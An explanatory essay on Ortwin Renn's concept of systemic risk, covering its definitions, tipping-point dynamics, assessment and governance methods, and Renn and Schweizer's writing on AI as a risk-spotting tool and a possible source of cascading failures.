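# Ortwin Renn's concept of systemic risks and its application to AI

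## What Renn and his colleagues mean by systemic risk

Systemic risk is the danger that a whole system a society depends on, such as its banks, power grid or climate, will break down or shift abruptly into a much worse state. The concept grew out of debates about international finance after the 1970s, and the crash of 2008 made it familiar. The German sociologist Ortwin Renn contributed to a 2002 study of such risks for the OECD. Since then he has worked to extend the concept to climate change, pandemics, cybersecurity and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

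Renn did much of this work at a Potsdam institute, now the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS), with co-authors from quite different fields. Klaus Lucas held the chair of technical thermodynamics at Aachen, according to the biographies in *Systemic Risks* (2018), by Lucas, Renn and Jaeger. His background partly explains why the concept contains so much physics. Carlo Jaeger is a Swiss economist and chairman of the Global Climate Forum. Pia-Johanna Schweizer headed a research group at the Potsdam institute and edited a special issue of the journal *Risk Analysis* on the subject with Renn, according to RIFS's *Systemic Risk* (2022).

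Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) give the fullest statement of the concept in *Things are different today*, which appeared in print in 2019. The paper begins with conventional risks, for which firms, governments and scientists can reasonably estimate the damage and the probability, and take measures designed for each risk alone. Insurance and safety rules have worked well for such risks. In Germany, fatal accidents at work fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014, and fatal heart attacks and strokes fell from 109 to 62 per 100,000 people between 1992 and 2002. The paper also reports a fall in "traffic accidents" from 22,000 in 1972 to 3,700 in 2014, though figures that low are almost certainly for deaths. Risk management is only part of the explanation for such gains. In *Systemic Risks*, Renn (2016) attributes the long rise in life expectancy largely to diet, medicine, welfare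 and hygiene.

The same article contrasts a school fire with mad cow disease in Britain. When a school catches fire, sprinklers and drills protect the children, insurance pays for the building, and lessons resume within days. The cause, damage and remedy are all in one place. Mad cow disease affected not only farmers but also the animal feed industry, the national economy, public health procedures and politics. People refused British beef although, in Renn's view, the evidence pointed to little danger. Harm that spreads from the system where it began into others is a spillover.

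### Three definitions the paper rejects

In 2003 the OECD called a risk systemic if it "affects the systems on which society depends", and gave health, transport, the environment and telecommunications as examples. Renn and colleagues point out that the OECD report does not specify how large the impact has to be, how large a group has to be to count as a society, or how heavily it has to depend on the system. They see no plausible way to set these thresholds.

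The economists George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, also in 2003, defined systemic risk as the risk "of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to its parts, with most of the parts failing together. The 2017 paper argues that this definition is far too broad, because it covers even the death of an animal or the lighting of a match. More seriously, it covers the bankruptcy of a single bank, which the concept was meant to distinguish from a threat to the banking system as a whole.

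Renn had changed his mind, since only a year earlier he had called the Kaufman and Scott definition robust enough to cover the global climate. In 2018 he moved halfway back. Lucas and colleagues, writing with him, accept the definition on the assumption that the system provides a vital service, which rules out a broken car or sewing machine. That is a sensible repair, and it is closer to the view of Dwyer, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, who thought the definition reasonably clear in *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009). But "vital service" raises the same questions of degree that Renn and his colleagues had put to the OECD in 2017.

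The third definition comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which staff at the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements wrote for the G20 finance ministers. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. Renn and his colleagues object that nobody can say in advance which harm counts as serious or which events could cause it. They also object that the definition covers only one system, whose borders are unclear.

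Renn and his co-authors leave out the definition closest to their own. In *Defining Systemic Risk*, Hendricks (2009) defined systemic risk as the risk of a shift from one equilibrium to a much worse one, which self-reinforcing feedback makes hard to reverse. The idea of tipping was therefore already present in the financial debate. Renn and his co-authors extend it beyond finance and explain more fully how such a shift comes about.

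### The concept and its model case

Renn and his colleagues draw four properties of systemic risk from model cases: the financial crisis, climate change, and international tensions that could lead to a third world war.

- Systemic risks are global.
- They are highly interconnected, so that causes form a web and not a chain.
- They are non-linear, which means that effects are out of proportion to causes and that there are often tipping points nobody knows beforehand.
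- They are stochastic, or partly random, so that more than one future is possible from the same starting point.

The paper's explanation is that many individual actions produce a pattern in the whole system, the pattern in turn influences how the individuals act, and outside pressures change how stable the pattern is.

The financial crisis of 2008 illustrates the concept. In calm periods, a few variables, such as interest rates, inflation and the dollar's role as reserve currency, describe world finance well enough. The decades before the crisis were mostly calm, but conditions around the financial system were changing. Globalisation tied banks and markets more closely together. Banks had once depended on national regulators, but now the regulators depended on global markets. Private debt and inequality within countries both grew. Inequality raised the demand for credit, and governments supported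 the supply of credit to avoid social tension. Deregulation increased both inequality and lending. Renn and his colleagues also consider public debt, but they find neither a mechanism by which it made the system more fragile nor evidence that it did.

These pressures pushed the system to a bifurcation point, where the old pattern no longer holds and small chance events determine which of several paths the system takes. In this account, the chance event was the quick sequence of dealings that ended in the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Key decision-makers judged that world finance could collapse, with catastrophic results, and intervened dramatically to stabilise it. The system survived, but Renn notes that fairly healthy institutions also suffered and taxpayers paid the bill.

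In Renn's account, the financial crash left few attractive investments, so speculators moved into food, and the prices of rice and maize rose. Poor countries borrowed to feed their people, and many West African states suspended investment in health care shortly before Ebola broke out. Renn says only that a link between the crash and the epidemic cannot be ruled out. Each step is plausible, but he doesn't estimate the size of any of them, so the account is best read as an illustration of what a long spillover might look like.

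Economists also dispute the central part of the account. The Stanford economist John Taylor blames government for triggering the crisis. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010), he points to interest rates that stayed too low for too long and to improvised bailouts that spread panic. In *Systemic risk and the role of government* (2009), he dates the low rates to 2002–2005 and links them to the housing boom. Renn's scheme could easily absorb this version by adding monetary policy to the outside pressures, but because it is so flexible, it does not show which pressure mattered most.

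Taylor also cites a study by Craig Furfine of overnight loans between American banks. If the largest borrower failed, the other banks that failed as a result would hold less than 1 percent of all bank assets, and at a loss rate of 5 percent no other bank would fail. Furfine looked at one market and left out second-round reactions, so his result hardly refutes contagion. But it does suggest that "interconnected" has to mean more than banks owing each other money. Banks with similar portfolios can fail together even if they have never lent to each other.

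### Control parameters, order parameters and tipping

Renn and his colleagues draw on physics to explain the mechanism behind the sudden break, and Lucas and colleagues use the laser as their example. At first the laser's atoms give off light in many different waves, as an ordinary lamp does. An outside source then pumps in energy. This energy is the control parameter, an external quantity that governs how stable the present state is. Past a threshold, the lamp-like state becomes unstable, the waves compete, and one of them grows until it forces the atoms that produce it into step. That wave is the order parameter, a variable that describes the pattern of the whole system without the need to follow each atom.

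In finance, private debt and inequality would correspond to the pumping energy, and interest rates and inflation to the wave. Renn and colleagues suggest that the rivalry between the United States and China is a control parameter for global finance in this century.

A short equation shows why slow pressure can have sudden results. It is a standard illustration and does not come from Renn:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

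Here x is the state of the system (the order parameter) and r is the outside pressure (the control parameter). The system comes to rest where the right-hand side is zero. When r = 0, it can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. Suppose it starts at −1 and r rises slowly. The state rises to about −0.88 at r = 0.2 and about −0.63 at r = 0.38, and neither change looks alarming. Just past r = 0.385, however, the lower resting point, by then near −0.58, disappears, and x climbs to about 1.15.

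Undoing the last small increase in r does not bring x back down. If r returns to 0.38, x stays close to 1.15, and even at r = 0 it is still 1. It drops back only when r falls below about −0.385. Physicists call this lag hysteresis.

Random shocks can tip the system. At r = 0.2, a shock has to raise x by about 0.67 to do this, but at r = 0.38, about 0.11 is enough. The failure of a single bank could therefore be harmless one year but tip the system a few years later if r has risen.

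The equation is simpler than Renn's picture in that it leads to only one outcome past the threshold, whereas a bifurcation point in his sense opens several. Lucas and colleagues chose a different mathematical example, the logistic map, to show that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, though it does not model any actual crisis. The map computes each value from the one before by the rule xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ). For r below 3, the values settle down to a single number. Just above 3, they alternate between two, and beyond roughly 3.57 they mostly become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a quite different path.

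A tipping point is a systemic risk only when someone regards one of the futures it could lead to as catastrophic. Some tipping points are harmless, such as those in lasers, and Renn and his colleagues think that some transitions are necessary, such as leaving the present, environmentally destructive path of growth. They explain what "catastrophic" means with lexicographic preferences, named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Someone with such preferences may refuse to give up the world's coral reefs for any amount of economic growth, without being irrational or badly informed, while another person would give them up for enough growth.

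So two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether they face a systemic risk. Renn and his colleagues also write that agents face a systemic risk if they *believe* that catastrophic futures are among the possible ones. Taken literally, this means that a regulator who saw no danger in 2006 faced no systemic risk. They can hardly mean this, since they complain about ignored warning signals in the same paper. The definition makes more sense if the possible futures are a matter of fact and people's values determine only which of them count as catastrophic.

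### How the list of properties changed

The first item dropped was "global", which Lucas and colleagues replaced with "transboundary" in 2018. The new term fits their examples better because these include the fish in a river and the power grids of Switzerland and Italy.

The larger change came with *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives*, a paper by Renn, Schweizer and five others that appeared online in 2020 and in *Risk Analysis* in 2022. As summarised in RIFS's *New Solutions for Addressing Systemic Risks* (2020), the paper characterises systemic risks by high complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and effects beyond the system of origin. Ambiguity means that people can defend several readings of the same evidence, or several views of what is acceptable. Unlike the 2017 properties, which describe how a system behaves, uncertainty and ambiguity describe what people know about the system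 and how they judge it. With ambiguity, the list now includes disagreement over values, which the earlier argument had introduced at its end through lexicographic preferences.

Tipping points and chance did not vanish from Renn's work. Renn (2021), in *New challenges for risk analysis. Systemic risks*, names both, next to complexity and transboundary effects, and adds that such risks often get less public attention than they deserve. Liu and Renn (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, return to four properties: complex networks with feedback, non-linear effects with tipping points and hysteresis, causes that cross political and sectoral borders, and random relationships under deep uncertainty. Dense causal links and harm that crosses boundaries appear in every version from 2018 on. The short definition that they credit to Renn and Schweizer is close to the OECD's after all: a threat to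 the working of systems of critical importance for society, which may spread to other systems. They count AI among the technological systems where such threats can arise. (The EU AI Act uses the term with a legal definition of its own.)

### Systemic risk and polycrisis

A polycrisis is several crises at once whose effects interact and make one another worse. The usual example is the pandemic, Russia's war on Ukraine and climate change. Drawing on earlier work by Lawrence, Janzwood and others, Liu and Renn distinguish polycrisis from systemic risk in three ways. First, researchers who study systemic risk focus mainly on the time before the damage and on prevention, while those who study polycrisis are more concerned with coping once the crises have arrived. Second, a systemic risk generally arises within one system, while a polycrisis entangles several. Third, systemic risk researchers stress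 the complexity of the interacting risks, while polycrisis researchers stress the complexity of the environment in which those risks arise.

The clearest difference between a systemic risk and a polycrisis is timing. Schröder (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risks*, the institute's press release on the article, writes that crises have already happened and risks have not. The number of systems involved distinguishes them less clearly, because Renn's concept of systemic risk includes spillover into other systems. In practice, the two terms often describe successive stages. There was a systemic risk in finance before Lehman fell, and "polycrisis" became the better word once bank losses, recession and political instability worsened one another.

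### The charge of imprecision

Taylor wants a definition that helps decide when a government may rescue a failing firm. As long as the term stays vague, he argues, any firm in trouble can claim "systemic risk" and frighten the government into a bailout. He considers economists' disagreements about how to measure inflation or unemployment minor by comparison. In 2015, Getmansky and colleagues complained more broadly that the literature's definitions lack precision and clarity. Liu and Renn report this criticism without answering it.

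In their 2017 paper, Renn and his colleagues offer an answer, at least to Taylor. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that people grasp many concepts through typical examples and the resemblances between them, and that no single standard definition is necessary. They say concepts can help or hinder understanding, and can make some actions look legitimate and others not, but are not themselves true or false. Taylor's doubts tend to discredit intervention. Christian Noyer, then governor of the French central bank, drew the opposite lesson from the crisis and called systemic risk the risk that regulation had failed to capture.

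This is a fair defence of working without a dictionary definition, but it does not help Taylor, who needs a yes-or-no answer about a particular firm. Renn and his colleagues also fault the OECD for not saying how large an impact must be, yet they set no threshold for "global" or "highly interconnected" themselves. Comparing a new risk with their model cases works when the two are similar, as with another banking panic. The less the risk resembles the 2008 financial crisis or climate change, the more its classification depends on judgement.

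It may still be possible to measure systemic risk one system at a time. The paper cites work by Battiston and others showing that, in stress tests, a bank's position in the financial network matters at least as much as its size. A common vocabulary across fields is further off. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a 2026 research agenda, still lists a shared language for describing how risk spreads as something researchers need.

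### How far the physics carries over

Lucas and colleagues claim that very different systems show the same basic patterns of behaviour, whether they consist of molecules, insects or voters. They call this homomorphism and regard the evidence for it as overwhelming. Much of that evidence is a list of similarities between epidemics, blackouts, financial crashes and revolutions. They also mention possible warning signs, such as the ratio of local uprisings to police interventions before a revolution, but do not say what ratio should prompt a warning.

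A more detailed case is N. J. Saam's 1999 simulation of military coups in Thailand, which Renn and colleagues describe as a proof of concept for this kind of modelling. Simulated citizens switch between supporting democracy and supporting military rule, with probabilities that depend on what others think and on shared conditions. The model produces stretches of calm broken by coups, much like Thailand's record. Such a mechanism could therefore produce the pattern, though the simulation does not show that real coups happen this way.

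The main obstacle is that nobody has laws of interaction for people like those that physics provides for the laser. Modellers of a society have to assume the probabilities with which people change their minds, and Lucas and colleagues accept that the results are scenarios, not predictions. Renn and colleagues add that people act on wishes and beliefs and talk to one another, and that the decision-makers who use a model are part of the system it describes. A public forecast of a bank run, for example, can start one.

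Other researchers give this gap more weight. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* treats human agency as the missing link between accounts from the natural and social sciences. *Measuring, modeling, and managing systemic risk* identifies free will, collective indecision and responsibility as the features that distinguish human systems.

Taylor gives a good example of what human agency can do. Russia's default in 1998 shook markets around the world, but Argentina's in 2001 did not, although the world economy was in worse shape. He credits the main shareholders of the International Monetary Fund, who had tried in the intervening years to clarify when a bailout would and would not come. If he is right, within three years people deliberately changed how a shock spreads. The analogy with physics is still a useful guide to what to look for, especially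 slow pressure beneath an apparently stable surface. But it cannot show where the threshold lies, and anyone who claims that a particular society or market is close to one needs evidence from that society or market.

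## How they propose to assess and govern systemic risks

### Why ordinary risk management falls short

In ordinary risk assessment, analysts identify a hazard, work out who is exposed to it, estimate how much harm a given exposure does, and calculate how likely different amounts of damage are. This works well for a hazard like a pesticide in food. Liu and Renn argue that it fails for systemic risks because analysts assess hazards one at a time and mostly ignore place and timing, so they miss how one kind of damage triggers or worsens another.

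Governments divide up the work in the same way. Almost every country has separate bodies for natural hazards, technical accidents, pollution and health, and each pursues its own mandate. A flood agency may impose expensive building rules that make houses safer, but fewer people can then afford them, and this worsens poverty, which is another agency's responsibility. Replacing a fossil-fuelled power plant with a solar one can likewise lower the risk to the climate but raise the risk of blackouts after dark.

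A competent conventional cost-benefit study could include rents or blackouts if someone had the job of looking at both. Much of the problem is therefore how responsibilities are divided, which better models alone will not solve.

Trial and error depends on learning from bad results, but a system heading for a tipping point may produce only good ones, as Renn (2022) points out in *The Systemic Risk Perspective*. Before 2008, people in finance knew that they should not inflate asset values without real backing, but they expected to get out before the collapse. By the time the losses came, it was too late to learn from them. Societies would have to act before any damage is visible, which is difficult when the measures are expensive or unpopular.

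### Do people pay systemic risks too little attention?

In *Social perception of systemic risks* (2022), Schweizer, Goble and Renn try to explain the lack of public attention that Renn complains about. They build on an approach that Renn, Roger Kasperson and others developed in the late 1980s to describe how media, institutions and conversation make a risk seem larger or smaller, and how people's reactions can change the risk itself. According to *The social amplification of risk framework*, a 2022 review, the approach is a conceptual framework and not a theory. It can organise an explanation of low attention, but showing that attention is low requires separate evidence.

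Renn's chapter gives four reasons why people neglect systemic risks. People look for causes close by in time and space, so it seems far-fetched that their car's exhaust could contribute to a flood in Bangladesh. When scientists speak in probabilities, many listeners conclude that the scientists do not know. People cannot see or taste most modern hazards, so they have to trust someone, and many now choose whom to trust by passing impressions, such as who came across well on a talk show. Finally, social media make it easy to avoid opinions that might change one's mind.

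The evidence is mostly indirect. Renn relies on earlier psychological research, German surveys and his own observations. About 78 percent of Germans believed that life had become riskier over the previous two decades, although life expectancy was rising. In 2010 more than 67 percent were worried about genetically modified food, which was hardly on sale in Germany. These figures suggest that people overrate some small or well-controlled risks, but they do not show that people underrate systemic ones.

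Renn also describes two focus groups, one that feared the expansion of mobile phone networks would harm its health and one that wanted the expansion. When a member of each group typed the same question about electromagnetic fields into Google, the top result on the first laptop was about cows getting cancer, while the top result on the second was a prediction of no problems. The example is vivid but covers only two laptops. It also partly weakens his argument, since the searches had reinforced one group's fear of a risk.

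Renn grants that people know about the danger of climate change, his main example. Schweizer and Renn (2019), in *Governance of Systemic Risks for Disaster Prevention and Mitigation*, also write that the public already regards many systemic risks as highly relevant, yet very little happens. This evidence better supports the claim that action is weak. Perception may be one cause. A simpler one may be that a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, a problem that even a perfectly informed public would face. A direct test would compare the attention that many different risks receive with the harm they are likely to do, but Renn's chapter doesn't do this.

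Renn wants to replace trial and error with simulations in which people can pass a tipping point without real damage. He thinks the simulations need a credible story to have any effect, and suggests that science fiction authors might help write them.

### What each assessment method can show

Liu and Renn recommend several methods for studying systems whose parts affect one another. A hospital that depends on the power grid can illustrate what each method contributes.

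Agent-based models simulate many people or organisations, each following its own rules, and show the combined effect of their behaviour. In a blackout, thousands of households might stay at home, drive away or head for the hospital because it still has light. The model can show how an unplanned crowd forms and whether an early announcement would prevent it. As with the simulated coups in Thailand, the result depends on the behaviour the modeller assumes.

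System dynamics models track totals, such as fuel in storage, staff on duty and patients waiting, rather than individuals. They also include the feedback and delays between these totals. For example, when tired staff fall ill, the others become more tired. These models can show how slowly growing strain leads to a sudden breakdown, and which early signs to watch for.

Network models map the connections between, for example, a hospital, its fuel depot, the substations and the phone masts. They can show which failure would spread furthest and where a backup would stop it. Liu and Renn want these maps to also cover communication, power and legal responsibility, because a hospital may have a good fuel supplier but nobody with the authority to give the hospital priority.

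Stress tests expose a system to extreme but plausible conditions, usually in a simulation. Banks and their regulators have used them widely since the 2008 crisis. If the hospital's generators have fuel for 48 hours, a test with a 72-hour blackout shows whether more would arrive in time. In a reverse stress test, planners start from a known weakness and look for events that could cause a failure there. If all the fuel comes over one bridge, a flood could stop deliveries, but so could a strike or a lorry accident, which planners may never have listed as threats to the power supply.

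The argument for testing many scenarios is based on "black swans", events that seem very unlikely but would do enormous damage. Any particular one will probably never happen, but there are many of them. If there were 200, each independent and with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Liu and Renn conclude that if a system can cope with a variety of imagined black swans, managers can be fairly confident that it will survive the real one. This follows only if the imagined events strike the same weak points as the real one. For example, a hospital could pass ten tests of its power supply and still be unable to cope with an attack on its patient records.

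The same difficulty affects an example from Schweizer and Renn. They think a stress test that went beyond the accidents the Fukushima nuclear plant was designed for could have shown that its emergency generator was too close to the sea defences. But the test could have shown this only if someone had thought to include a large enough tsunami.

Liu and Renn also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to draw a system's boundaries and that many of the models are still experimental. Machine learning, which they also recommend, is most reliable when data are plentiful and the system is fairly stable. This suggests it is weakest near a tipping point, where a warning would be most useful. If data are missing, they propose that experts classify possibilities as certain, highly probable, possible but unlikely, or absurd. According to *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global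 polycrisis* (2025), modelling must improve before it can give governments and firms with tight budgets the estimates of likelihood and severity they need.

### Three kinds of resilience

Since nobody can foresee every shock, Liu and Renn also want managers to strengthen the systems that shocks would hit. They distinguish three kinds of resilience, which a river town could show after a flood:

- **Bounce-back resilience:** the town repairs its dikes and reopens as fast as possible.
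- **Adaptive resilience:** it learns from the flood and builds higher dikes and a better warning system.
- **Transformative resilience:** it moves homes off the flood plain and gives the land back to the river.

Bouncing back to its previous state is usually the quickest option for the town, but it also restores whatever made the town vulnerable. Transformation may remove the cause of that vulnerability, but people lose their homes. Resilience also involves losses in ordinary times. Schweizer and Renn give the example of frequent small wildfires, which cost forest owners money but prevent a catastrophic fire later.

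Liu and Renn also propose an approach modelled on evolution. Engineers would make many randomly altered digital copies of a system, expose them to various shocks and use the one that performed best as a blueprint. They would not have to pick a single threat in advance, but the result would be only as good as their model of the real system.

### From expert analysis to public deliberation

Whether the town should rebuild or move depends partly on what its people value, so the authors propose more than better analysis. Managers should assess how a measure would affect every sector it touches and which other risks it might increase. Specialised agencies should cooperate, from the departments of a single firm to ministries and United Nations programmes. Stakeholders and citizens should also take part, because they often know local conditions better than experts do, and because science cannot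 determine how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

For this last part Liu and Renn adopt the analytic-deliberative process, which the US National Academy of Sciences has advocated. Experts from different fields first work out together what each option would do. Representatives of organised groups and the public then discuss which option is most desirable.

Invented figures for the building rules in the flood-prone area show how this could work. Suppose a town has to choose between strict rules and a higher dike. In the first step, hydrologists, engineers and housing economists estimate the effects of each over 30 years. After costs, the rules would save €40 million in flood damage but leave the town with 300 fewer affordable homes, while the dike would save €25 million and leave it with 50 fewer. Compared with the dike, the rules would save €15 million more but lose 250 more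 homes, or €60,000 saved for each additional home lost.

In the second step, tenants, landowners, builders, insurers and randomly selected residents discuss whether an affordable home is worth more than €60,000 to the town. If it is, they should prefer the dike. The experts can calculate the figure, but they have no special authority to decide whether a home is worth that much. The residents may also ask the experts for more analysis, for example if someone remembers that the last flood came up through the storm drains, which neither option would fix.

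Schweizer and Renn match the kind of discussion to the problem. They recommend a debate among experts when causes are disputed, a strategy based on resilience when uncertainty persists, and wider public involvement when people disagree about values or what the evidence means. But systemic risks tend to combine all three difficulties, so the most demanding procedure would be needed most of the time.

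Renn says there is good evidence that people who share responsibility for a decision are more willing to deal with complicated facts and consider others than they would be in a pub conversation. But Liu and Renn admit that it can be hard to persuade authorities to share power and citizens to take part. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* also warns that meetings favour people who can easily travel or have good internet access. These may not be the people at risk, such as those who live on a flood plain.

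### Speed, authority and results

Liu and Renn acknowledge that good dialogue takes time, and no government can convene a citizens' assembly during a bank run. They do not answer this objection directly, but much of the participation they propose concerns preparedness, which implies that people should settle the main trade-offs before a crisis. That could work for floods, where the choices are foreseeable, but it would help much less in an unexpected crisis.

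The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss body that brought scientists, officials and companies together from 2003 to 2023, recommended "planned adaptive regulation". This means designing a rule from the start so that regulators collect data on its effects and revise it. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, note that the monitoring costs money and that frequent changes make policy less stable.

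It is less clear who would be in charge. Liu and Renn call for cooperation but name no body that would settle a disagreement between, for example, a housing ministry and a flood agency. RIFS, summarising the 2022 article on perception, recommends commissions that span disciplines and authorities. Schweizer and Renn want an independent institution to assess systemic risks and give early warning. Such bodies could advise a ministry, but they could not overrule it unless someone gave them the power to do so.

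The IRGC is the closest thing to a test of this idea. Renn led the development of its risk governance framework, in which users frame a problem, assess both the physical risk and people's concerns, judge whether the risk is tolerable, and manage it. He also co-authored the retrospective by Morgan and colleagues, so it is an account by insiders.

They credit the council with taking up neglected subjects early, such as solar radiation management, which means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight. In 2017 the council also challenged the belief that Europe regulates more cautiously than the United States. It found Europe stricter on hormones in beef, for example, but the United States stricter on mad cow disease. Researchers in China have applied the framework to problems from food safety to campus bullying. A former OECD director called the council "the scout before the caravan", meaning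 that it guided policymakers but left them to make the rules.

The council's neutrality had limits. Its board was uncomfortable releasing the 2010 report on solar radiation management as an official product, so the report appeared as a signed opinion piece. Funding was a larger problem, and after 2012 most of it came from the council's host, the technical university EPFL in Lausanne. Other funders were hard to find because the council was an academic institution that worked as a think tank for an international audience. After exploring mergers, the leadership closed the council and transferred its assets to a Swiss energy research laboratory.

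According to an endnote, the IRGC struggled to get involved in advising on risks that cross borders and sectors, where several institutions have to cooperate. Systemic risks are of this kind, so the IRGC's history gives little reason to expect that a respected adviser without formal powers could bring separate agencies together.

Morgan and colleagues say that it was difficult to measure the council's influence beyond anecdotes. Researchers continued to cite its guidelines, but citations do not show that any risk became smaller. Liu and Renn likewise concede that what they say about assessment, governance and communication is still largely a set of hypotheses. They call for case studies, pilot programmes and comparisons between systems of governance.

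Renn's evidence on round tables covers how participants behave, but not whether later floods or crashes do less harm. A reduction in harm is hard to establish because there is little to measure when a crisis doesn't happen. Some parts of the programme would be easier to check, such as whether the banks or hospitals that did best in stress tests suffered less damage in later shocks.

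## What Renn and Schweizer have said about AI

Renn has written about digital technology since at least 2018, often with Schweizer, but little of this work concerns AI. Their longest text on AI is a 2021 chapter of about five pages, which treats AI as a tool for finding new risks. In 2025 Liu and Renn again recommended AI as a tool, and in a single sentence they also named it among the technologies whose disruption could spread.

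### Digitalisation first

*Der Wandel der Schutzziele im Verlauf der Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt* (Renn, 2018) is about how the goals of workplace protection change as work becomes digital. In December 2020, at the German government's Digital Summit, Renn presented a paper on the "systemic" opportunities and risks of digitalisation, written with Schweizer and Grischa Beier, a colleague at the Potsdam institute. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability's summary, *Digitalisation creates opportunities and risks for sustainability* (2020), the risks include the digital sector's carbon emissions, short-lived smartphones, lost jobs and abuse on social media, which anonymity makes easier. AI appears once in the summary, as a way to help with the complicated logistics of using one industry's waste as another's raw material.

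The same three authors returned to the subject in 2021 with *The Opportunities and Risks of Digitalisation for Sustainable Development*, published in the journal *GAIA*. The institute's announcement of the paper does not mention AI. The authors want developers, users and regulators to consider environmental, economic and social effects together, with clear rules for data security and wide public participation. "Systemic" here describes a way of looking at technology, and not every risk on the list is a systemic risk in Renn's sense. For example, a phone that nobody can repair adds to waste but does not threaten a vital system.

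Renn and Schweizer come closer to the concept of systemic risks when they say that digital services can create path dependencies, in which early choices narrow later ones. These are hard to reverse unless someone notices them early. For example, a city that has built all its records around one supplier's software cannot easily undo that choice. This resembles hysteresis, although a city can become dependent in this way without any sudden change.

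*Risks and opportunities of the digital transformation*, an article on developing countries by Renn, Beier and Matthess, also mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that could help the circular economy. To show how unequally countries share in the digital economy, the article reports that five countries accounted for 74 percent of robot installations, and ten economies for more than 90 percent of the value added in making information technology in 2017. It does not discuss what would happen to everyone else if one of those few producers failed, a question that an analyst of systemic risk might also ask.

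### A tool for spotting emerging risks

Schweizer and Renn addressed AI directly in a chapter for the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, published in *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?* (Ammon, Dössel and colleagues, 2021). The chapter is about emerging risks, for which people know little or nothing about the possible losses and their probability. Some are visible but poorly understood, such as those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, while others are entirely unknown. With Covid-19, information was available, but the scale of the danger was unforeseeable or underestimated. Familiar risks can also combine into a new one, and this is where emerging and systemic risks overlap.

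Systemic risks often give off weak, scattered signals before they do serious damage. The statistics insurers use work badly for rare events with enormous losses. Schweizer and Renn therefore see a use for AI in searching large amounts of data for early signals, such as a few odd pneumonia cases in the records of different hospitals.

They explain that this is difficult because machine learning needs many examples, and emerging risks by definition provide few. Someone has to choose other data to train the system on and specify which patterns it should look for, without knowing exactly what the danger will look like. More data does not necessarily provide more information, since many of the patterns will be due to chance.

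To illustrate the last problem with invented numbers, suppose a system checks 10,000 patterns a year, of which ten point to real new risks. If it flagged nine of those ten and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, experts would have to investigate just over 500 alarms, of which fewer than 2 percent would be genuine.

This is why Schweizer and Renn want people to set the criteria that separate signal from noise. They concede that people make mistakes too, but argue that people know they are fallible and can question their own decisions. They also recommend "red teams", which safety researchers use for nuclear plants and oil rigs. A red team looks for weak points and forces the other teams to spell out their basic assumptions. Schweizer and Renn think people should continue to make the ethical judgements about how to respond, after a discussion that includes the public.

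Their other argument for human involvement is that only humans have so far managed abduction, the philosopher C. S. Peirce's term for creatively forming a hypothesis to explain something unexpected. That claim is now hard to maintain, because AI systems routinely propose explanations for surprising results. The shortage of data is a more lasting obstacle. A more capable system can draw on knowledge from other fields, but it still has no records of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

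The academy's working group, which included Renn and Schweizer, did warn of harm from AI. In the group's joint recommendations, Ammon and colleagues write that people may accept an AI system's results without thinking, or without being able to trace how it reached them, so that errors and discrimination go uncorrected. They add that in some cases it would be irresponsible *not* to use AI. Their concern is bad or unfair decisions, and they do not discuss how such decisions might tip a whole system.

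*KI und Arbeitsschutz* (Renn, 2023), a one-page editorial in the journal *Technische Sicherheit*, discusses AI and safety at work. Its subtitle translates as "a sober assessment of the opportunities and risks". Workplace accidents are one of Renn's standard examples of a conventional risk that societies have learned to control, so the topic alone gives no reason to think he was treating AI as a systemic risk.

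### The two roles of AI in the 2025 review

In their review of polycrisis and systemic risk, Liu and Renn first mention AI in a survey of how different disciplines understand systemic risk. Under engineering, they write that disruptions in systems such as cybersecurity, AI and critical infrastructure can have widespread, cascading effects on anything from national security to personal privacy. They treat AI here as a system whose failure can spread to others, as a power grid's can, but do not describe how this would happen. One of the two works they cite for the passage is a 2021 study of how industry recovers when disasters cut several lifelines at once.

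Liu and Renn devote a full paragraph to the second role, AI as a method for assessing systemic risks. They call it the "new kid on the block" among such methods and list it separately from machine learning, although most current AI is based on machine learning. They expect AI to find patterns that other methods miss, combine social, economic and environmental data, and improve its predictions as new data arrive. They consider it particularly useful for identifying emerging risks and adapting to rapid change.

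This is more confident than the academy chapter, where the main difficulty was the lack of data on emerging risks. Liu and Renn cite work on AI in financial markets and on modelling complex systems, but they do not compare AI's forecasts with those from other methods. Systemic risks matter most when a system stops being stable, and a page later Liu and Renn do warn that machine learning works best in fairly stable systems.

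### Forecasting from data before a tipping point

The equation used earlier to illustrate tipping, dx/dt = r + x − x³, shows how a forecast can go wrong. Suppose analysts observe the system at rest while the outside pressure r rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The state x is −1, −0.95, −0.88 and −0.79. They train two simple models on these four points and ask for a forecast at r = 0.4:

| Model | Forecast of x at r = 0.4 |
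|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to the four points | −0.73 |
| Flexible curve through all four points | −0.66 |
| Actual resting state | 1.16 |

Both models miss the jump, and a normal test would not have exposed the problem. At r = 0.25, which was not in the training data, both would have been off by less than 0.01. An excellent record in calm conditions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform after the system tips.

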